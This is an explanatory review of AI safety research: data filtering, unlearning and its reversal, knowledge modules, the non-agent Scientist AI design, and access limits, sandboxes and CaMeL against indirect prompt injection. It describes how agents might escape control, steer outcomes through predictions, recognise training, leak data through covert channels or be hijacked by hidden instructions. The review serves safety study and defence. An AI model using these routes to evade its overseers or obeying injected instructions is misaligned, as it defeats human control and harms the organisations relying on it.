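If an article about indoor farming mentions salmonella in one sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label individual tokens instead. In one version, the unwanted tokens stay in the training text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces them.

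The researchers' models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. The largest model trained with the stricter version of the filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model had used about 1/30 as much. Both kinds of filtering became more effective relative to no filtering as the models grew.

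Each further improvement in prediction takes a larger increase in computation than the last, so even a factor of 7,000 in computation can correspond to a modest difference in prediction. But the filtered models did lose medical knowledge, scoring close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than before in biology and about as well in other sciences.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much retraining their models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. With the strictest filter, the models needed 13 times as much text as with a leading unlearning method, but with document filtering they needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over circuit breaking, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the subject, the method it is compared with and the measure used. Larger models needed less retraining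 in proportion to their original training, so by this measure filtering weakened with size, though more slowly than unlearning did.

One objection to filtering is that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the placeholder model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is enough to refuse a whole subject, but it may not support finer rules, because the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

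### Why unlearning often only hides knowledge

Filtering has to happen before training and requires labeling an enormous amount of text. Unlearning changes a finished model so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge or skill, and it needs only a small set of examples. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three common unlearning methods. Each uses a "forget set" of examples the model should no longer handle well and a "retain set" of examples it should still handle.

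The most direct method, called gradient difference, adjusts the model to minimise

−L_forget + L_retain

where L measures how badly the model predicts the text in each set. The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at the forget set. Maximising entropy has a less extreme aim, which is to make the model treat every possible next token as equally likely when it reads text from the forget set. Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity. It pushes this activity in a random direction for the forget set and keeps it close to the original for the retain set. RMU is the method that Rathi and Radford used for comparison.

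A model can satisfy the first two objectives by behaving as though it lacks certain knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested whether perfect behaviour would be enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

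When the researchers later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to copy the same English model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. The same thing happened with arithmetic when the skill to forget was multiplication and division. The formerly bilingual model had evidently kept something useful for Korean in its parameters, though nobody could have found it from the model's answers.

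One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that retraining usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability instead of changing the ability itself. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a related geometric account, in which one standard method moves the model to a narrow low point in its training objective, where even a small change to the parameters can reverse the unlearning. Methods designed to find a broad, flat low point resist such changes better.

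Retraining can still quickly undo the leading methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what state-of-the-art methods had supposedly removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that retraining can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant methods within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

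Newer methods try to harden the model against later retraining, with mixed results. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes one such method, which tries to remove deceptive behaviour. In one model, deceptive answers stayed at about 4% after retraining on ten examples but rose to about 85% after 25. In a second model, the hardening still roughly halved the deception that returned after 25 examples. These results may not apply to removing knowledge of biology, because deception is a behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that hardened methods do poorly because each prepares for only a narrow class of tampering, and proposes training against a wider variety.

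Even complete removal might not be enough. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) concludes that measuring how much information a model contains at release can't by itself guarantee that it will be slow to relearn what was removed. A guarantee would also need to restrict how the retraining proceeds. A good chemist who has never heard of a certain compound will learn about it faster than a beginner, and a model that knows the subjects related to a missing one may have the same advantage.

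### Copying the model without its hidden knowledge

The third model in the Korean experiment suggests a remedy. Distillation means training one model, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. If a developer applies unlearning to the teacher and then trains a student from random parameters, the student learns the teacher's visible behaviour but not the Korean that may remain in the teacher's parameters. Lee and colleagues found that students trained this way relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

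Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the teacher and repairing it. The starting point is

new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + αβ × random noise

where α controls the damage and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and as α approaches 1 almost nothing of the old model remains. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. Higher values of α make relearning slower but require more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

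Those figures come from small models of language and arithmetic. When the researchers tried the method on Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed the relearning of weapons-related biology and computer security. But the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between safety and usefulness. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A developer with more resources might do better, but the experiment doesn't show this.

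How well distillation keeps an unwanted skill out of the student also depends on how thoroughly the teacher has unlearned it. In the arithmetic tests, RMU left the teacher with more of the unwanted skill and less of the wanted skill than maximising entropy did, and distilling the RMU teacher gave a weaker result. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning before distilling could add little cost, but it only helps if nobody publishes or steals the original teacher.

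### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering depends on accurate labels. A larger model may learn a subject from a smaller share of its training text, so a few missed documents can matter more as models improve. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to make labelling mistakes less harmful by storing knowledge of the dangerous subject in its own part of the network.

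The researchers reserve a small set of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only these parameters change. On some of the text labelled as safe, the researchers switch the reserved parameters off so that the model learns to work without them. The model trains normally on all other text. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

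Unlabelled text could teach the subject to the rest of the network, but in practice the reserved parameters absorb most of what it teaches, apparently because they already handle similar text and so receive larger updates. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or about 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of what the labels had missed. Among models of 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of this knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in the larger ones.

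Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Retraining took 350 steps to restore that knowledge, compared with 50 steps after RMU. Relearning biology also took 350 steps after a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, but the filtered model lost useful knowledge of those subjects. Confining biology to the reserved parameters slowed the learning of general knowledge as much as wasting 5 or 6% of the computation would have. The models are small, and Shilov and colleagues treat the results as a proof of concept. They also expect their models to have the same weakness to information in the prompt that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models.

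Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once by adding four small modules to a model with 800 million parameters. There was one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. A developer can switch on any combination, which gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run. Training five versions on separately filtered data would have taken five times as much compute. When every document had a label, switching off a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering did.

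With labels on only half the data, the modules did better than filtering. The researchers measured how far through training an ordinary model would have to be to predict text on the removed subjects equally well, and found it was 60% of the way for the modules and 85% for filtering. The 60% partly reflects general language ability, since much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is how to write English. In their larger experiments, with models of up to 5 billion parameters and complete labels, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened with model size.

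This arrangement suits developers who want to give a virologist abilities that they withhold from the public. But the full model still contains the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who can switch the modules on can restore it at once. A developer that publishes a model would have to delete the modules from the published copy. Inside the company, the limit is only as strong as the rules about who can switch them on. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would spread knowledge confined to a module through the rest of the network.

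### Can useful and dangerous ability be separated?

All these methods require someone to specify what the model should lose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for weapons-related biology because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no special knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained on less toxic data, and these didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models.

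Even within a precisely defined subject, dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Much of what a person needs to know to make a vaccine also bears on making a weapon. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the unwanted documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. A developer who wanted to catch nearly all the unwanted documents would therefore discard more good documents than bad ones. Better classifiers could reduce the waste, but developers would still have to decide what to do with documents that teach both uses.

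Software flaws are a harder case. The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built learned from academic papers on the subject, while ordinary code remained available to the rest of the model. The experiment therefore shows that developers can isolate the security literature, but not that they can isolate the ability to find flaws. A programmer who understands how code will handle unexpected input can repair it or break into it. Removing that understanding from a model would make it write worse software.

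Persuasion and long-range planning are probably harder still to remove. Settling a disputed invoice may take six weeks of letters, reminders and checks, and an agent that can manage this has much of what it needs to obtain the finance director's credentials over the same period. If it can write a convincing letter to a supplier, it can also write a convincing note to the manager who signs large payments. Almost any account of someone pursuing a goal or making a case helps teach these skills, so a filter thorough enough to keep a model from learning them would leave very little to train on.

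Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Developers might still remove some specialised knowledge, such as detailed accounts of past break-ins. An agent would then have to rediscover the techniques, which could slow it considerably if it were a mediocre programmer but much less if it were an excellent one.

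Keeping dangerous abilities out of a model is more useful against some dangers than others. Removing weapons knowledge mainly protects against people who would misuse the model. An agent trying to escape its operators' control would rely more on planning, persuasion and programming, which developers can't easily remove from a model they want to do office work.

### What developers have done

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they had checked the results.

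In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported trying to weaken computer-security skills during training. The company made its more capable Claude Mythos Preview available only to a limited group because of those skills. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, ITPro quotes the company as saying it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". This measure differs from a refusal, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes it separately from the new checks that detect and block risky requests.

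It is hard to tell whether the attempt worked. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at computer security, but it was also less capable in general, so the earlier Opus 4.6 is a better comparison. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi read Anthropic's system card, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, as showing that Opus 4.7 was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about equally good at computer security. The reduction may explain this, or the new training may have improved other skills more. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction.

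The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, shows why the distinction between ability and refusal matters. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its computer-security tests when it ran without safeguards, but that the two performed about equally well with safeguards on.

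## The view that the most capable systems should not be agents

A model can know how to plan and persuade without using that knowledge to pursue a goal. A program that predicts whether a fraudster could talk a clerk into making a payment has to know a lot about persuasion, but if it only reports a probability, it isn't trying to persuade anyone. Some researchers therefore want the most capable systems to be very intelligent without being agents. The systems would explain, predict and answer questions, and people would decide what to do.

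### Oracles, tools and services

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published an analysis of question-answering oracles. They thought that an oracle would be safer than an AI that could act freely, but that it might still manipulate people through its answers. They therefore wanted to both confine the oracle and control its motives.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. A tool AI would likewise calculate which action best served some aim and show the user its reasoning and the alternatives, whereas an agent would carry out the action. Karnofsky thought that people worried about advanced AI had neglected tool AI.

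Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services in 2019. He argued that a large collection of systems, each with a bounded task, could together do everything people want from a general AI. One service might read a company's invoices, another might match them to orders, and a third might draft letters. Other services would automate the research needed to build new ones, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system having a long-term goal.

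Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar position in his essay *Keep the Future Human* because he is concerned about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow carefully managed systems with two of these properties, and would build more general abilities by combining components that people can monitor. When a component acts autonomously, he wants a guarantee that limits its scope, with a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

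Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in 2025 that developers should not build systems in which a model writes and runs new code without human constraints. Their argument, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that the risks to people grow as they give up control. They ranked systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls, with these systems at the top. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. In between, the model chooses between branches of the program, calls tools, and decides whether to take another step. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. Their proposal still permits agents that people supervise.

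### How Scientist AI would work

The most detailed design for a non-agent comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that plays chess is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that gives accurate odds on chess games has no preference about who wins, but its trainers could introduce one by counting errors about one player's wins twice as heavily.

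Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and reduce the possible actions to reporting probabilities. It has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories that explain the data in terms of causes and effects. It should produce each theory T in proportion to its probability given the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and has a short description. Each extra bit in the description halves the theory's starting weight.

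The second part, an inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = sum over T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose a supplier's email asks the company to use a new bank account. One theory, with a probability of 70%, is that the supplier has changed banks, in which case paying has a 1% chance of losing the money. The other is that a thief wrote the email, in which case the chance is 95%. Weighting the two theories by their probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about a 29% chance of loss, whereas a model that used only the more likely theory would report 1%.

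Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average across them, using practice examples that the world model can generate. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules. Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to similarly become more accurate as developers give it more computing power, even without more real data. But the world model could still miss a good theory. They compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter.

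Neither part should acquire goals from its training objective. The world model learns to match the probabilities of theories, and the inference machine learns to match the average. Training does not reward either part for what happens after someone reads an answer. The inference machine also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.

The training text is another problem, because people write to persuade, boast and deceive. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a remedy called contextualization, which presents statements in the training data as claims and leaves the system to infer whether they are true. For example, the data would record that someone wrote in an email that a supplier had changed banks. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making them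 without having to treat the claims as true.

Contextualization is still mostly a specification. The group's formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets requirements for this step but gives no completed algorithm. It also assumes that the system will learn what "X is true" means in subjects where nearly all its data consists of people's claims.

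### Blocking an agent's risky actions

Scientist AI could also check the actions of an ordinary agent. When the invoice agent proposes a payment, the checker would estimate the chance that the payment violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, such as "don't expose the company to fraud". If the chance exceeds a threshold, it would block the payment. This reduces the danger that an agent will exploit a convenient reading of a vague rule.

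The safety case gives a more exact rule for deciding whether to release one of the predictor's own answers. It compares the odds of some specified harm if the system releases the answer with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer when

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the system withholds an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 5%, a log-odds increase of 1.65. It releases one that raises the risk from 50% to 60%, an increase of only 0.41, although this answer adds more than twice as many percentage points. Designers would have to decide whether they want this behavior. The rule also assumes that silence is safe, just as impact penalties assume that their default action is safe.

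A checker has to understand the actions it checks. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes an interview in which Bengio said it was really important for the checker to be at least as smart as the agent. Developers would therefore need to build two frontier systems, one of them by a method nobody has yet tried at that scale.

### When an answer changes the outcome

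An answer can affect the world even if the system giving it can do nothing else. Suppose a bank will collapse if a trusted oracle predicts that it will, because customers will withdraw their money, and will survive otherwise. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that asking the oracle to choose the better outcome would bring back the problem of specifying what people want, which oracles were supposed to avoid.

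The proposed solution is a system that chooses its answer without considering the answer's consequences. One way to do this is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but that forecast may be wrong once people do see it. LawZero, the nonprofit through which Bengio's group now works, plans instead to ask a series of hypothetical questions, such as "How likely is a collapse if you announce a 10% chance of collapse?" Separate code, which people can audit, would then choose among the forecasts that would still be accurate once announced. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the system evaluates such hypotheticals accurately remains an open problem.

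In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues define this indifference mathematically as consequence-invariance. They swap futures that are equally likely before the system answers. If a predictor has no preference between these futures, its answers should swap in the same way.

They illustrate this with a marker on a number line, which moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker toward +10 without losing accuracy by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

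Consequence-invariance requires a predictor that outputs 3/4 at position +5 to output 1/4 at −5, because the two situations are mirror images. This rules out the predictor that steers toward +10, which outputs 3/4 at both positions. It doesn't rule out a predictor that steers toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries are available, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many a realistic set of questions would provide.

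### Could training produce a goal anyway?

A model may acquire a goal even if its training objective contains none. A theory in the world model might include a hidden agenda for the future, like the altered explanations in Cohen and colleagues' argument about imitators. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would make the theory longer, and longer theories get less weight. Ten extra bits would reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024.

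Averaging strengthens this reply. If an honest theory puts the risk of some action at 20%, and a dishonest one with 1/1,024 of its weight puts it at zero, the weighted average is still 19.98%. The dishonest theory can't lower the estimate much unless many similar theories add to its weight or the question itself makes it more plausible. The more serious worry is that the neural network won't compute the average faithfully, and that its errors will systematically serve some goal.

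The safety case addresses this with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is how many times larger training can make that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

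Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because major harm would usually require many false assurances that fit together, which random errors are unlikely to produce. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. Both expectations are plausible, but the inequality doesn't imply either. A network may need internal machinery for planning to predict people well, and this could make coordinated errors far more common among good predictors than among random predictors.

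The bound also does not cover unintentional errors, deliberate misuse, attacks through hidden instructions, or interactions between predictors. It measures harm using the same probabilities the system is trained to learn, so if the data contained no evidence of a hazard, a predictor could match those probabilities perfectly and still miss the hazard.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if Scientist AI had no goals, a user could supply one. For example, the user could ask which action is most likely to close an invoice, take that action, describe the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this loop would make the system an agent. The agent would have the predictor's intelligence and the user's goal, and a short program could run the loop without anybody watching.

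LawZero proposes restricting access to the system. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts, and not about how an agent would behave. A second copy of the system would filter out questions about an agent's behavior and any others likely to lead to serious harm.

The rules look easy to get around for ordinary goals. The question "Will this letter lead the supplier to withdraw its complaint?" is a request for a factual prediction, but a program could write 100 letters, ask it about each, and send the one with the highest probability. Banning such questions would make the system much less useful, since people often want predictions to help them choose between actions. The harm filter might still block the worst requests, but only while someone keeps it running, and anyone who stole the model could remove it.

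The design best addresses the concern that an AI will have a bad goal of its own. It could also remain effective as the AI becomes more capable, if more computing power does bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities. It offers much less protection against people who want an agent.

### Are agents simply better?

Many people want agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tool AIs tend to become agents, partly because agents have an economic advantage. A tool that drafts letters has to wait for a clerk to approve each one, while an agent can work through the night. So competition would push companies to stop requiring the clerk's approval.

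His second argument is that a system can learn and reason better if it chooses its own actions, such as which data to study, which experiment to run or which line of thought to continue. If so, removing a system's agency would also make it less intelligent. Recent progress gives this some support. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes how developers now reward models for sequences of actions that solve a problem, and reports that the best score on a test of real software tasks rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. The models also improved in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain required agency.

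Bengio's group tries to keep some of these advantages. Their 2025 proposal includes a network that suggests experiments in proportion to how much they would reduce uncertainty about the theories, and people would choose which ones to run. In LawZero's current design, a generator can freely explore arguments and hypotheses, while a separate estimator estimates how likely they are to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because a misleading argument does little harm if a neutral estimator evaluates it.

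This partly concedes Gwern's point. The search for good ideas may need something like agency, so LawZero gives the search to a generator that can't act without the estimator's approval. This works only if the estimator isn't fooled by the generator, which may become very good at making bad arguments look convincing.

Aguirre responds to the economic argument by saying that people would lose less than they expect. Scientists could use powerful tools to do better physics or medicine without handing over the research. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and that this would be a real loss. But he thinks waiting has an advantage, because people could still build more autonomous systems once they knew how to make them safe, whereas a disaster might be irreversible. This is a good argument for society as a whole to wait, but it gives a single company little reason to do so while its competitors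 sell agents.

### What LawZero has built and measured

Bengio announced LawZero in June 2025. TRT World reported that it had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers. In the near term, LawZero planned to adapt existing language models as guardrails. In the long term, it planned to train Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up their drives.

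By late 2026 the group had produced a detailed design and the formal safety case, but it doesn't appear to have published measurements of a working Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

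One experiment on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, either by switching off part of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have switched off activity in this way during training and sometimes add noise when running a model, so the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognise that it was in training. The experiment doesn't show whether Scientist AI would work, but it is relevant to anyone testing a system for hidden goals.

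### How to test whether a system is an agent

Researchers could turn the number line into an experiment by placing a trained predictor in simulated worlds where many different answers would come true if announced. They would let its answers affect what happens and check whether it brings about some outcomes more often than chance would explain. A circular track with a random starting point would work better than a line because no position on it is special, so if the marker kept ending up at the same place, the predictor would be steering it.

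The researchers would also need to show that the test can detect an agent. They could train a second predictor with a reward for reaching a certain position and check that the test detects it. They could then replace the track positions with outcomes that matter more to an agent with ordinary goals, such as staying switched on or getting more computing power, and repeat the test as the predictor becomes more capable.

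If a predictor never steered in 3,000 independent trials, researchers could be 95% confident that it steers in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar situations. That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show that the system has no goals. The predictor might steer only when the stakes are real, or behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues accept that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from a system's answers alone. Researchers would also have to inspect the training process for any signal that depends on the effects of the answers, and then try to build a steering predictor without one. If they succeeded, the central argument for Scientist AI would be much weaker.

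## The view that an agent's access should be restricted

A company that wants its invoices paid overnight needs an agent, even if a system that only answered questions would be safer. Security engineers accept that companies will use agents. They assume that an agent will eventually make a serious mistake or that an outsider will take control of it, so they limit what it can reach. Similarly, a bank can keep the vault keys from a new cashier without judging the cashier's character.

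An outsider can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an invoice or a web page. This is called indirect prompt injection. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions, or they can filter what it reads. But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

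A limit on access can give one. Suppose the bank refuses any payment by the invoice agent above €500 and allows at most 20 payments an hour. A clerk reviews the payments every two hours and can stop the agent. The most the company can lose between reviews is

€500 × 20 × 2 = €20,000

Provided the boundary holds, the calculated bound does not depend on the agent's goals or intelligence. It is the same for a confused agent, a hijacked one and a highly intelligent one that wants to empty the account.

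That proviso requires that the agent be unable to change the cap, open a second account or edit the list that the clerk reads. The clerk must also recognise bad payments and keep to the review schedule, because missing one review doubles the possible loss. The possible loss also depends on when the bank resets its count. If the bank resets it on the hour and the clerk reviews at half past, a two-hour period includes parts of three clock hours, so the agent could make 60 payments and lose €30,000. The bound covers only money, so it doesn't limit other damage, such as the agent emailing the customer list to a stranger.

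The company pays for this protection in convenience, because a person has to handle every honest invoice above €500.

### The confinement problem

Payments are fairly easy to limit because they all pass through the bank, but information can leave in many more ways. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the program to use the data without passing any of it to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

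The program could leak data in obvious ways, such as saving it in a file that its owner can open or sending the owner a message. It could also use channels that have a legitimate purpose. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, for example, the program could encode a few bits of data in the amount. Or it could alternate between heavy calculation and reading from the disk, so that another program on the same machine could detect a signal in the computer's changing speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

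Total isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson thought it quite impractical, since even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The customer would determine everything the confined program sends through the remaining channels, including the bill, and the operating system would enforce this, by slowing the program down if necessary.

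Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Bostrom's example of an AI that sends radio waves from a sealed computer illustrates the same problem. For customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much a channel can carry. Whether a slow leak is tolerable may depend on the size of the secret. At one bit a second, a program could leak a 16-character password in about two minutes, but it would need more than 100,000 years to leak a language model whose parameters fill 500 gigabytes.

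Confinement also doesn't make a program do its job properly. An invoice agent that leaks nothing can still pay the wrong supplier. Lampson noted that bad work leaves evidence in the output, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

### Sandboxes, permissions and approvals

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's engineers argue that a sandbox for an agent has to restrict both files and network connections, because an agent with unrestricted access to one can use it to get around the restrictions on the other. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, describes a sandbox with network access off by default and file changes restricted to the current project.

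Most useful agents need some contact with the outside. The standard way to decide how much is least privilege, one of the design principles Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders but not change them, and it needs no access to the payroll.

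An agent needs different permissions for different tasks, so permissions that cover a whole day's work will be too broad for most of it. A company could instead give the agent short-lived credentials, such as one that lets it pay a single batch of invoices and expires after an hour. Anyone who stole that credential would be unable to use it once it expired.

The company can require a person's approval before the agent does something irreversible, such as sending a large payment abroad. But people stop reading requests that they see too often. A manager who had to approve 20 payments an hour would see 160 in a working day, and by the afternoon would probably be approving them without reading them. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, have both identified this fatigue as a weakness of approval. Approval works better if the company reserves it for a few consequential acts.

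Researchers, AI developers and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. Their companion report on agents, published in July, sets out ten principles and describes how far practice has developed for each. Six of the principles directly concern access.

| Principle | What it would mean for the invoice agent | State of practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
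| Least privilege | It can pay only the current batch | Among the clearest areas of agreement, but not yet an enforceable rule |
| Traceable identity | Its credentials show who authorised it | Cloud companies already offer this, though agents that exist only briefly are hard to identify |
| Auditability | It leaves a record that it can't alter | Regulators broadly agree on automatic, tamper-evident logs, and some companies have built parts of the system |
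| Interruptibility | The clerk can stop it with a control it can't reach | Wide agreement on the stop control, while ways of undoing an agent's actions are still developing |
| Human oversight | A manager approves irreversible payments | Major platforms offer approvals, but approving each action is already showing strain |
| Multi-agent stability | An error by one agent doesn't spread to others | One of the newest principles, with many open problems |

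The more mature principles come from ordinary computer security, where engineers have had decades to develop tools. However, the table mostly lists what organisations recommend or sell, and their agreement is weak evidence that a measure would stop a capable agent.

The companion report also covers only agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and leaves out agents that work exactly as built but effectively pursue the wrong goal. This omission matters little for a payment cap but much more for human oversight, because an agent with the wrong goal may write its approval requests so that a tired manager will sign them.

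### Separating instructions from data

Least privilege doesn't stop a hijacker from misusing the permissions an agent needs. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to prevent the hijacking. It divides the agent's work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The second reads emails, documents and other untrusted text, but has no tools.

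Ordinary software then runs the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how this software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool use.

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay all invoices that match a purchase order. The first model writes a program that, for each invoice, has the second model extract the supplier and the amount, then pays the invoice if they match the order. One invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the ledger to a stranger. The instruction may fool the second model, but that model can't send email, and the program contains no step that does.

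A fraudulent invoice could still cause the second model to report the wrong bank account, and the program would then pay a thief without departing from its plan. The rules are meant to prevent this, for example by requiring every account number to come from the company's supplier database rather than the invoice.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original CaMeL, tested whether this protection still works when several agents work together. They adapted a set of simulated office tasks so that a coordinating agent delegated work to specialist agents, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

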